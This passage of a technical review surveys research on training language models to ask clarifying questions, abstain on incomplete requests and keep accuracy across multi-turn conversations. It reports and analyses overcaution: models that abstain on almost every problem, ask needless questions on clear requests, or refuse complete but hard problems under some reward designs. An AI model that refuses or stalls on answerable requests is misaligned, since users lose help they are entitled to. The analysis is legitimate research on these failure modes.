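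Training with an impatient user gave no advantage, even when the test user was impatient. The researchers had expected this training to teach the model to ask the most valuable questions early. But the reward counted every detail equally, so asking about a large object before a minor one did not raise it. The impatient user also answered fewer questions, which may have given the model less to learn from.

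M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to recreate photographs with an image generator. Each person used both the untrained model and the version trained with a patient user. They answered up to 15 questions per image and could stop at any time. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images also moved closer to the photographs, gaining 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

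The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and got longer answers, so the total dialogue grew from 195 words to 267. People may have stopped sooner because they had already said what mattered, or because each question took more work to answer. The better images and shorter sessions fit the first explanation, but the researchers didn't measure how tiring people found the questions.

### Credit for early turns and the cost of simulation

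Even a conversation that ends well can include useless questions. M R and colleagues gave everything the model wrote in a conversation the same advantage: the conversation's reward minus the average reward for 32 conversations about the same request. Suppose that, during such training on the snowball problem, a model asked about Jay's speed, his opponent, his target and the melting, and then answered correctly. The useless question about his opponent would get as much credit as the others. The model can learn to avoid that question only if conversations that include it get lower rewards on average.

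CollabLLM avoids some of this confusion by comparing different replies at the same point in a conversation. Its estimates are still rough, because each is based on three continuations. Suppose that one question leads to the right answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If only the final answer counts, three continuations of each will rank the better question higher 54% of the time, tie 28%, and rank the worse one higher 18%. More continuations would improve the estimate but take more compute.

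Scoring a single reply in CollabLLM can take six simulated user messages and six more replies from the model. The two training runs of M R and colleagues used about 150,000 conversations. Each request had about eight hidden details on average, so that comes to roughly a million simulated answers, while the people in their study answered 1,757 questions in total.

### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

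To check whether their model was exploiting a cooperative simulator, M R and colleagues had a language model review 667 of the simulated user's answers to the model trained with a patient user. Almost none volunteered a detail that the model hadn't asked about. But 31% contained two or more hidden details, even though the simulator was told to give one at a time, and most of the questions named only a topic. In the human study, the trained model also asked broad questions, such as what the background should include. People gave longer answers to these, so this approach worked with them too, although it left more of the writing to the user.

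Real people were less patient than the simulated users. With a limit of 15 questions, the impatient simulated user would answer nine or ten on average, while participants answered a median of three. But participants' requests already contained a median of 74 words, so they may have had less left to explain.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of user simulator matters. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant on general chat, using the same algorithm and the same language models to score whole conversations, and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, as in most such training, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

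In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time. The researchers also compared the assistants on 1,024 real conversations, with other language models as judges:

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
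|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, with a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, with assigned personalities | 61.3% |
| Role-playing, with personalities and a larger model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages, with a larger model | 75.0% |

Suh and colleagues attribute the weak results to how predictably role-playing users behave. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained with the role-playing user did worse when paired with the fine-tuned user, while an assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also did well with role-playing users.

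These results don't isolate clarifying questions, and they conflict in part with the other two studies. CollabLLM and the model of M R and colleagues both learned from role-playing users and still helped real people. Image descriptions have definite missing details, so the user's exact behaviour may matter less. That explanation fits CollabLLM less well, because its participants did open-ended writing, and Suh and colleagues found the largest disadvantage for role-playing users in creative writing. The three studies used different assistants, rewards and comparisons, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

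### Do the trained models also question complete requests?

M R and colleagues did not test complete requests, since every request in their simulations was missing at least one detail. They also trained the model only in fixed mode, where it never had to decide whether to ask. In open mode, the trained models generally stopped too soon and recovered fewer details. In the human study, participants decided when to stop, so it can't show whether the model would have stopped by itself once it had enough information.

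ACT has some protection against unnecessary questions, because a question about a request labelled complete always becomes the rejected reply. Its tests include both complete and ambiguous requests, but the main results don't give a separate rate of unnecessary questions. On the database task, ACT chose correctly between asking and answering 99.9% of the time after training on 250 conversations, so unnecessary questions must have been very rare. Supervised fine-tuning did almost as well, at 99.8%. A language model had created the ambiguous requests by altering clear ones, which may have made them easy to recognise. On a reading-comprehension task with the same amount of data, ACT's macro F1 for this choice was only 53.3.

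Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models to choose between asking a question and answering directly. Their Llama 2 model answered 44% of requests directly, and its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time. Given the mix of requests in the test, this implies that it asked questions on roughly 58% of the ambiguous requests and 53% of the clear ones. A model that always asked would have matched the labels 60% of the time. The trained model was somewhat better than random choice at picking clear requests that it could answer correctly, with an accuracy of 61.9% compared with 55.4%. The two-turn labels reward questions that improve the model's answer, which is a different target from human judgments of ambiguity.

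CollabLLM has the most informative test. After training on code, the model answered questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous:

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

Wu and colleagues describe CollabLLM's accuracy on clear questions as high, but its rate of unnecessary questions almost tripled, from 9.6% to 27.7%. If 23% of requests are underspecified, as in Herlihy and colleagues' sample, these rates mean about 8 more useful questions per 100 requests and 14 more unnecessary ones. If the most likely reading of an underspecified request is right 70% of the time, and the model always answers correctly once it knows the right reading, the change is worthwhile only if the inconvenience of a question to the user is less than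 about 11% of the value of a right answer.

The test used a task that CollabLLM had not trained on, so the model might judge better on familiar ones. But its training offered little practice in answering complete requests directly. The simulated user's published instructions were to make vague or incomplete requests early in the conversation.

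## Can one reward treat complete and incomplete requests differently?

To avoid unnecessary questions like CollabLLM's, a developer can mix complete and incomplete requests in training and score them by different rules. A reply to a complete request scores 1 if it is correct, a reply to an incomplete one scores 1 if it asks a clarifying question or abstains, and any other reply scores 0. The developer knows which rule applies, usually because the incomplete requests are complete ones with something deleted, but the model is given only the request.

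Let $c$ be the probability that a request is complete, judging by its text alone, and $q$ the probability that the model answers correctly if it is. An answer has an expected reward of $cq$, and a question has $1-c$, so answering is better when

$$cq > 1-c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad c > \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

A model that solves every complete request should answer when $c$ is above 50%. If it solves only a quarter of them, $c$ has to be above 80%. This reward therefore also favours not answering problems that are complete but hard.

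### Rewarding any reply that isn't an answer

Wang and colleagues apply the idea to single prompts in a method called ICPO (illocution-calibrated policy optimization):

1. DeepSeek-V3 removes one or two conditions at random from a maths problem.
2. The model in training writes eight replies to each problem, original or altered.
3. On an original problem, a reply earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
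4. On an altered problem, DeepSeek-V3 sorts the replies into Laban and Hayashi's categories. Clarification, interrogation, discussion, hedging and refusal all earn 1, and an answer attempt earns 0.
5. GRPO updates the model on both kinds of problem.

In the earlier example, six of the eight replies to the opening snowball message were guesses and two were questions. ICPO gives each question an advantage of +1.73 instead of −0.38, and gives every guess −0.58, including the one that happened to be correct.

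The researchers also used ICPO to train the two Qwen2.5 models from their experiment with ordinary verifiable rewards, and repeated the tests on competition maths and piece-by-piece conversations:

| Training | 1.5B, competition maths | 1.5B, conversations | 7B, competition maths | 7B, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 17.0% | 27.7% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary verifiable rewards | 22.9% | 26.1% | 37.8% | 47.2% |
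| ICPO | 23.0% | 32.8% | 38.2% | 55.4% |

Wang and colleagues report a 75% improvement in conversations over ordinary verifiable-reward training. Their table supports that figure only for the comparison with the untrained models, where accuracy rose by 93% and 56%. Compared with ordinary verifiable-reward training, accuracy rose by 26% (6.7 percentage points) for the smaller model and 17% (8.2 points) for the larger one.

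These are still useful gains for a method that never simulates a conversation. When a test reveals a request piece by piece, the request is incomplete at every turn before the last, so a habit learned on single prompts can apply at each of those turns and leave fewer wrong assumptions in the conversation. None of the methods designed only to preserve variety in the model's replies helped the 7B model as much.

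However, ICPO's reward does not single out useful questions. A model earns 1 for asking how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, but also for asking whom he is fighting or for refusing to answer. The test doesn't expose this weakness, because the simulated user supplies the missing facts whatever the model says. The test shows that the models learned to wait, but not that they could get facts from a user who volunteers nothing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) has a similar limitation, which its authors acknowledge. Its method rewards a model for asking, abstaining or giving an answer that depends on the missing value, but it scores a single reply and never trains the model to obtain that value.

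The steady competition scores suggest that ICPO didn't make the models refuse many of the complete problems they could solve. But the scores are weak evidence about whether the models refused harder problems. After ICPO, the 1.5B model solved only 3.2% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition, so it could have refused nearly all the rest without lowering its score.

### Scoring conversations that stop too early

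Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, apply the two rules to whole conversations. Their method, RLAAR, uses three kinds of rollout:

- The model receives a complete problem in one message and earns 1 for a correct answer.
- The model receives the problem one piece per turn and earns 1 if its last reply is correct.
- The model receives some of the pieces, but the conversation stops before the rest arrive. It earns 1 if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

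The reward depends only on the last reply, but the model isn't told which reply will be the last. A guess made before the model has all the facts gets no reward if the conversation ends there, and may mislead the model if the conversation continues.

Early in training, long conversations rarely end in a correct answer, which leaves the model little to learn from, so RLAAR lengthens them in stages. The model first practises on complete problems, and its average reward there sets a baseline. It then moves to problems split into two pieces, and the number of pieces rises by one, up to five, whenever its recent average reward reaches 80% of the baseline. In the last stage, the number of pieces varies at random, so the model can't learn to answer on a particular turn. By default, a tenth of the conversations in the second and third stages stop too early.

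The researchers trained three Qwen models on 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 programming problems, and tested them on the four sharded tasks with right or wrong answers. They measured the ratio of sharded to concatenated accuracy, and the share of unfinished conversations in which the model recognised that it couldn't solve the problem yet. GPT-4o judged the second measure, and agreed with human labels on 92% of the replies from one model and 97% of those from another. The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, were:

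| Task | Sharded accuracy, before → after | Sharded-to-concatenated ratio, before → after | Abstention score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 72.8 → 82.2 | 82.4 → 94.3 | 39.1 → 80.8 |
| Python functions | 35.0 → 44.8 | 58.3 → 70.9 | 28.9 → 72.3 |
| Database queries | 46.1 → 63.2 | 60.6 → 81.4 | 31.1 → 69.7 |
| Calls to software tools | 48.5 → 52.3 | 49.0 → 53.7 | 34.7 → 69.7 |
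| Average | 50.6 → 60.6 | 62.6 → 75.1 | 33.5 → 73.4 |

Average accuracy on the concatenated requests stayed at about 81%, so the ratio didn't rise because the model got worse at complete requests. The gain on database queries is especially encouraging because the training included none. Tool calls improved much less, and the model still lost almost half its concatenated accuracy on them when the requests arrived in pieces.

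Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to imitate the outputs of Gemini 2.5 Pro was less effective. Qwen3-8B's abstention score rose to 49.0%, but its ratio stayed at 62.7%.

In one sample conversation, the user asks how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes. An untrained model assumes that he wants ten plants, answers 10, and gives the same wrong answer after it has all the facts. The trained model abstains until the last message and then correctly answers 21. Its early replies also list facts it needs, although one word would be enough to earn the reward.

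### How much practice at abstaining is enough?

To see how the early-stopped conversations affect training, Li, Chen and colleagues varied their share for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share that stopped early in training | Sharded-to-concatenated ratio | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
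| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

(The paper's discussion gives 64.3% as an abstention score at a share of 50%, but in its table this figure is the ratio at 0%.)

When training included no conversations that were stopped early, the model got better at solving problems in conversation but abstained less than before training. Scoring the whole conversation was not enough to teach the model to wait before answering, because a reward for the final answer doesn't directly penalise earlier guesses, and this simulated user reveals every fact whether or not the model guesses.

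A share of 10% was enough to triple the abstention score. Larger shares brought small further gains at first, and beyond 20% they greatly reduced the model's ability to finish the problems. The expected reward suggests why. Suppose that a share $m$ of the conversations stop early, and that the text of a particular conversation gives no sign of whether anything is missing. Then $c = 1-m$, and answering is better only when

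$$q > \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

At a share of 10%, the model should answer if it would be right more than 11% of the time. This threshold rises to 43% at a share of 30%, 67% at 40%, and 100% at 50%, where answering is never better. After the default training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 60% of the sharded maths problems and 23% of the programming ones. So on conversations that look complete whether or not they are, it would do better to abstain on much of the programming at a share of 30%, and on much of the maths at 40%. This roughly matches the fall in the table.

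The staged training seems to help, but the evidence is less consistent. Using random lengths from the start gave a ratio of 63.2%, compared with 71.9% for the default stages. Requiring 90% of the baseline reward before each new stage gave almost the same result as requiring 80%, but took 470 steps instead of 90 to reach the last stage. Lowering the requirement to 60% reduced the ratio to 40.9%, well below the untrained model's. Li, Chen and colleagues think this model advanced too quickly to learn, but the model that skipped the stages entirely did much better. They published one score for each setting, so variation between runs may explain part of the pattern.

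### When a model abstains too much

A badly chosen reward can make a model abstain even when nothing is missing. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on complete school maths problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected reward of $p - (1-p)\lambda$, which is positive only when

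$$\lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The untrained model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was 2.34. When the penalty was a quarter of the threshold, the trained model abstained on 1% of new problems in one run and 3% in the other. When the penalty was four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts.

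Under Kalai and colleagues' scheme, the larger penalty of about 9.4 points means a model should answer only when it is more than about 90% confident, so the model should have kept answering most of the problems it had always solved. It learned to abstain in general instead of judging each problem.

The same reward can also affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", Granite-3.3-2B stopped answering altogether. Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it also gave fewer correct answers. This training hardly worked on open-ended questions, because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

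Some methods change the reward to keep the model from refusing too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes one for agents that search for information. The basic reward for refusing is $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of answering the question correctly, so answering is better when $p$ is above 50%. An adjustment then lowers the reward when the model refuses too often across a batch of questions and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

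In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) deduct 1 point when the model says "I don't know" to an answerable question, but nothing when it answers wrongly. If the model solves a quarter of complete requests and earns 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete one, it should answer when $c$, the probability that the request is complete, is above 44%. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 80%.

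Their reward also favors abstentions that explain what is missing. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. One of their examples defines $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. A reply that abstains and says $y$ is undefined earns the full point, but one that abstains and blames something else earns 0.3. A small language model compares the explanation with a reference. Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model improved at both abstaining and explaining while preserving its performance on answerable questions. The reward scores only that one reply, so it doesn't test whether the model could use the missing fact once supplied.

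### Separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, continue the conversation after a question. Their method, CIGAsk, has a reward for the timing of questions and another for their content, in addition to a score for the final answer. The timing reward uses labels from the dataset:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
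| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Compared with not asking, asking raises the reward by 0.6 for an ambiguous request and lowers it by 0.3 for a clear one. If the model can't distinguish the two, this part of the reward favours asking whenever the probability of ambiguity exceeds one in three.

The content reward measures how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model predict the correct answer:

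$$\text{gain} = \log P_0(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_0(y^* \mid h).$$

Here $P_0$ is the frozen copy's probability, $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the conversation up to and including the question, and $u$ is the user's reply. Suppose a user means the 1994 *Miracle on 34th Street*. If the frozen copy assigns Richard Attenborough a probability of 30% before the reply and 90% after it, the gain is 1.10. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.33. The reward for asking whether the user likes old films might be close to zero.

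The copy has to stay frozen because the reward would otherwise change as the model learns. When the model in training scored its own questions, its F1 for final answers fell from 79.5 to 60.7.

Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables and texts, with GPT-4o as the user, and tested versions with one or both of the extra rewards removed:

| Rewards in addition to answer quality | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1, all answers | F1, answers after a question |
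|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Content | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| Timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 | 76.8 |

When only the final answer was rewarded, the model asked about few of the ambiguous requests, even though a simulated user could reply. The timing reward accounts for most of the increase in questions, and the content reward made the answers that followed more accurate.

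Even so, the full method asked a question in response to about a quarter of the clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so these rates mean about 14 useful questions and 22 unnecessary ones per 100 requests. The content reward probably causes some of the unnecessary questions, since a user's reply can help the frozen copy even when the original request was clear.

This rate depends heavily on the starting model. With the same method, Gemma-2-9B asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, or about 13 useful questions and fewer than 3 unnecessary ones per 100 requests. The researchers ran each setting once, so it is hard to say how stable any of these figures are. Changing the timing reward from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the Qwen model's F1 by about 9 points.

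They also tested the Qwen model on two sets of factual questions it hadn't been trained on. The model asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% of those from NQ Open, which they see as appropriate restraint. But NQ Open comes from Natural Questions, where annotators looking for ambiguity found it in more than half of the questions. The low rate there may therefore mean that the model missed many ambiguities outside its training domain.

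### When the model can see that something is missing

A model learns when to ask much more easily if the input shows whether a request is complete. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested this decision in a simulated shop. A customer might ask, "What size is that jacket?", and the model receives a list of the objects the customer could mean. It can ask about features such as brand, price or position before choosing one. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question the model asks.

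The researchers first told an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only that it was a shopping assistant. It asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that did. The first figure overstates how often the model sought clarification, because the researchers counted almost any reply ending in a question mark as a question. On a smaller set of cases, 234 of the 368 first replies counted as questions were offers, such as offers to add an item to the cart, and only 6 asked which object the customer meant. The second figure probably understates how often the model failed to seek clarification, since offers counted as questions there too.

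The researchers then trained the model to imitate a program that is given the right object and picks the best questions. After 150 examples, the model was already almost always right about whether to ask. But in every case that needed no question, the list contained just one object, so the model only had to check whether the list had more than one entry.

Deciding when to stop asking was harder. Khebour and Krishnaswamy continued from the model that had imitated the program, using GRPO, another reinforcement learning method called ArCHer, and their own method, BACE. BACE leaves the model that writes the questions unchanged and trains a separate component to choose between its question and its answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method asked the right number of questions and named the right object:

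| Questions needed | Imitation | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97.6 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Two | 85.9 | 66.0 | 62.3 | 85.3 |
| Three or more | 47.9 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 56.2 |

GRPO and ArCHer often stopped one question too soon. BACE learned to keep asking while more than one object remained, but it also received an updated list of the remaining objects, which the other methods had to infer and most chatbot requests don't include.

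### Labels that the text doesn't reveal

ICPO and RLAAR label a request as incomplete because the researchers removed or withheld part of it. If ICPO removes the melting from the snowball problem, the rest still looks complete and has a sensible answer, 3 hours. But ICPO gives that answer a reward of 0 because the problem is labeled incomplete. RLAAR does the same if it stops the conversation just before the user mentions the melting. The model might learn to ask about melting, but it might also learn to treat complete problems as incomplete. Wang and colleagues do not describe any check that their altered problems are unsolvable.

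Models can also learn to ask questions without learning what information is missing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes training data made by deleting information from reports of software problems. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B often asked about details that were still in the report and relied on generic questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to correct both faults.

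Knowing how much information is missing also gives a model an advantage it wouldn't have in a real conversation. Without that knowledge, the models trained by M R and colleagues got answers to between 0.45 and 4.78 fewer questions on average, depending on the model and the user.

The proportion of incomplete requests in training also matters, because a model relies on it when unsure whether a request is complete. Too few may make the model answer too readily, and too many may make it abstain too often. Incomplete requests made up 10% of RLAAR's conversations and about 30% of Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning data. Zhang and colleagues analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information, while earlier estimates for chatbots were as low as about a fifth.

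Tests built like the training data can hide these problems. RLAAR's maths training and maths test both use pieces of problems from the same school collection, so its gain on database queries is better evidence that the skill carries over. A stronger test would use requests that people typed, labelled by the people who wrote them. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, models with 8 billion to more than 120 billion parameters asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of the cases that lacked critical information. The ICPO, RLAAR and CIGAsk studies did not test on real chatbot requests.

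## Do single-turn and multi-turn training help or harm each other?

ICPO and RLAAR improved performance in conversations without lowering accuracy on complete problems, so the two kinds of training don't have to conflict. The result depends largely on how a developer combines them. A developer can train on single-turn examples first and conversations afterwards, or mix both in one run. A third option is to keep separate weights, either as two whole models or as one model with two adapters (small sets of added weights) and a router that chooses between them.

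Training on one objective and then the other reconciles them only if the model keeps its earlier scores after the second stage, because new training can overwrite old skills. A model trained on a mix of both should score nearly as well on each kind of task as a model trained on that kind for the whole run. Separate weights can't overwrite each other, but the router has to choose between them correctly from the text alone. The snowball problem looks complete at its fourth turn, so a router would probably choose the weights trained to answer at once.

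### Adding conversations to the training data

Graf and colleagues tested whether earlier conversation changes the quality of a model's replies. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a single-turn chat benchmark, and put up to seven related requests before each one. GPT-4 wrote the replies to these requests, so every model received the same conversation. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each model's final reply was better than its reply to the same instruction alone. A win rate of 50% means the conversation made no difference. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, while Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%.

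The researchers took real prompts from chatbot users and had GPT-4.1 write user messages to come before each one, either paraphrases of the prompt or related questions. Some training sets also included conversations in which language models played both sides. They trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on these data and evaluated it on two single-turn tests: IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU, which measures knowledge.

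| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Win rate against its own single-turn replies | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original supervised fine-tuning | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Further supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference training on single-turn data | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference training with 20,000 conversations added | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

The win rate rose by 12.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 9.2 with preference training. Preference training helped even when the new conversations made up less than 5% of its data. But supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score on each single-turn test by about 5 points, while preference training did not lower any of them.

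Graf and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning depends more on the quality of the example replies than preference training does. A model that imitates examples also copies their weaknesses, whereas preference training teaches it the difference between a better reply and a worse one. This may be part of the reason, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote the examples, and both are stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model that learned from them.

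The arrangement of the training may matter as much as the method. The supervised run came after the original fine-tuning and used only new data, so it included no examples to maintain the old skills. The preference run mixed the new conversations with all of Olmo's original preference data. Its training method, DPO, also measures every change against the starting model, which tends to limit drift. The experiment changed both the method and the arrangement, so it can't show which one protected the single-turn scores.

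In a control experiment, the researchers cut each training conversation down to one exchange. Supervised fine-tuning still lowered IFEval to 73.0 and MMLU to 59.7, so the multi-turn format didn't cause these drops. It also raised the win rate to 40.2%, nearly as high as the 41.9% from the full conversations, so most of that gain didn't require multi-turn examples. The full conversations made more difference on a second measure, which compares the model's replies with GPT-4's. The original model scored 13.9 points lower on this measure in conversation than on single prompts. Training on single exchanges reduced the gap to 8.6 points, and training on full conversations reduced it to 4.9.

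### Multi-turn examples that made conversations worse

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to call software tools. One copy practised on about 700 single-turn examples and the other on about 700 multi-turn examples. The researchers tested both on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for this skill:

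| Training | Multi-turn tasks | Single-turn, synthetic requests | Single-turn, user-contributed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 |
| Single-turn examples | 20.2 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Multi-turn examples | 15.9 | 88.6 | 80.7 |

Multi-turn training lowered the multi-turn score by 6.8 points. Single-turn training lowered it by 2.5 points, and the researchers say the score was largely preserved. They trained each copy of the model only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

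The researchers suspect that errors built up over the turns in the multi-turn examples. The two copies also differed in other ways. The researchers removed single-turn examples that the model already solved every time, but didn't filter the multi-turn ones. They also required the single-turn copy to write out its reasoning in a fixed format before calling a tool.

The multi-turn copy was also trained on a single-turn objective. Its reward depended on whether the next tool call matched the one in the recorded conversation, which is $J_{\text{single}}$ with the history $h_j$ as the prompt. A model that took a different route to the same result would get no reward. The study therefore shows the risk of training on poor multi-turn data, but provides little evidence about rewards for whole conversations.

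Liu, Qian and colleagues later got better results with better data. When they trained the model on 2,600 carefully filtered multi-turn examples, its multi-turn score rose from 37.2 to 39.4 and its single-turn score stayed at 84.8. An improved system prompt had already raised the multi-turn score from 22.7 to 37.2 without training. After training on about 6,000 examples, the model also improved on a different benchmark, ACEBench, from 64.7 to 79.5 on multi-turn tasks and from 66.5 to 80.0 on single-turn tasks.

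### Practice at trying again

A simpler kind of multi-turn training gives the model a complete problem and lets it try again after a wrong answer. The only new information is that the last answer was wrong, so the model learns to revise its answers but gets no practice at waiting for missing information.

*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) trained two copies of a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the same 8,000 questions. The first copy had one attempt at each question. The second had between one and five, chosen at random, and a message after each wrong answer gave the number of attempts left. About a fifth of the second copy's questions allowed only one attempt, so its training mixed single-turn and multi-turn questions.

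On five maths tests, the copy trained with several attempts averaged 45.6% with one attempt and 52.5% with two, while the copy trained with a single attempt averaged 42.3% and 43.2%. Practice at revising clearly helped the model revise, but its lead on the first attempt is less certain because the average gives AIME 2024, with 30 problems, the same weight as MATH500, with 500. On first attempts, the multi-attempt copy solved two more AIME problems and scored 10 points higher on AMC 2023, another small test. It scored 2 points lower on MATH500, or ten problems, and 3.6 points lower on OlympiadBench. Across all five tests, the single-attempt copy solved more problems on the first attempt.

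Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, offer a reason why single-turn training leaves a model so poor at revising. When their single-turn-trained model failed five times in a row, all five answers were the same in about 70% of cases. Reinforcement learning makes a model's output more predictable, so the model is more likely to repeat a wrong answer whatever the user says.

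Copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were trained to respond to "try again", with a reward that shrank with each extra turn and a penalty for repetition. They solved 88.5% of the maths problems within five turns, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. Their first answers reportedly improved somewhat too.

A second group at Tencent reached the opposite conclusion a few months later. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) object that the earlier comparison gave the single-turn model independent attempts and the multi-turn model attempts with feedback. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter model on school maths, some with single-turn training and some with multi-turn, and tested every copy with and without feedback. Both kinds of training led to similar success within eight turns, but the multi-turn copies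 were worse at answering without feedback.

The rewards may explain much of this disagreement. In two of Liu, Song and colleagues' three versions, a correct answer earned 1 point whether it came on the first turn or the eighth, so the model had no incentive to get it right the first time. The third version paid

$$r = \frac{1}{\log_2(t+1)}$$

for a correct answer on turn $t$, which is 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. With this reward, the loss on single-turn answers was smaller. Liu, Wang and colleagues' reward also declined with each turn.

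The test settings may explain more of it. Liu, Song and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should make eight independent attempts at a problem almost identical. Their single-turn score would then be close to the accuracy of one answer. The single-turn copy scored about the same on this measure as with eight turns of feedback, so it may have gained little from being told it was wrong. That would agree with Liu, Wang and colleagues' finding that such models repeat themselves.

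Liu, Song and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks in which the model has complete information from the start. When a request is incomplete, training with several attempts could even encourage guessing. Chung and colleagues chose not to penalise early wrong answers so that the model would explore, but a model trained this way has little incentive to ask how fast Jay makes snowballs before it gives an answer in hours.

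### Using single-turn answers as an anchor

Single-turn ability can also help repair a model's behaviour in conversation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term contextual inertia for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning after new facts have made it wrong. In one example, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy. Before the user gives the hourly price, the model invents an insurance policy that covers 80% of the bill. When the user supplies the price, the model still applies the insurance and answers $600 instead of the correct $3,000.

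The researchers had GPT-4o compare each model's final reply with the one just before it. The two were usually very similar, whether the final answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o also traced more than 70% of wrong final answers to earlier replies. Its judgment is weaker evidence than Huang and colleagues' experiment, which measured the effect of deleting earlier replies, but both point to those replies as the cause.

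Their training method, RLSTA (reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors), works on the last reply of a conversation:

1. GPT-4o splits school maths problems into pieces. In some conversations the user adds one piece per turn. In others, the user starts with a full problem that contains wrong values and then corrects them.
2. A model replies to each message. The researchers keep only the conversations in which the model to be trained does worse than it would with all the correct facts in one message.
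3. The model writes eight new versions of the last reply, and GRPO updates it on their rewards.

The reward adds a small bonus to the usual check of the answer:

$$R = R_v + \tfrac{1}{8} R_s, \qquad R_s = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_0\big(m_t \mid x_{\text{full}},\, m_{<t}\big) \right)^{1/n}.$$

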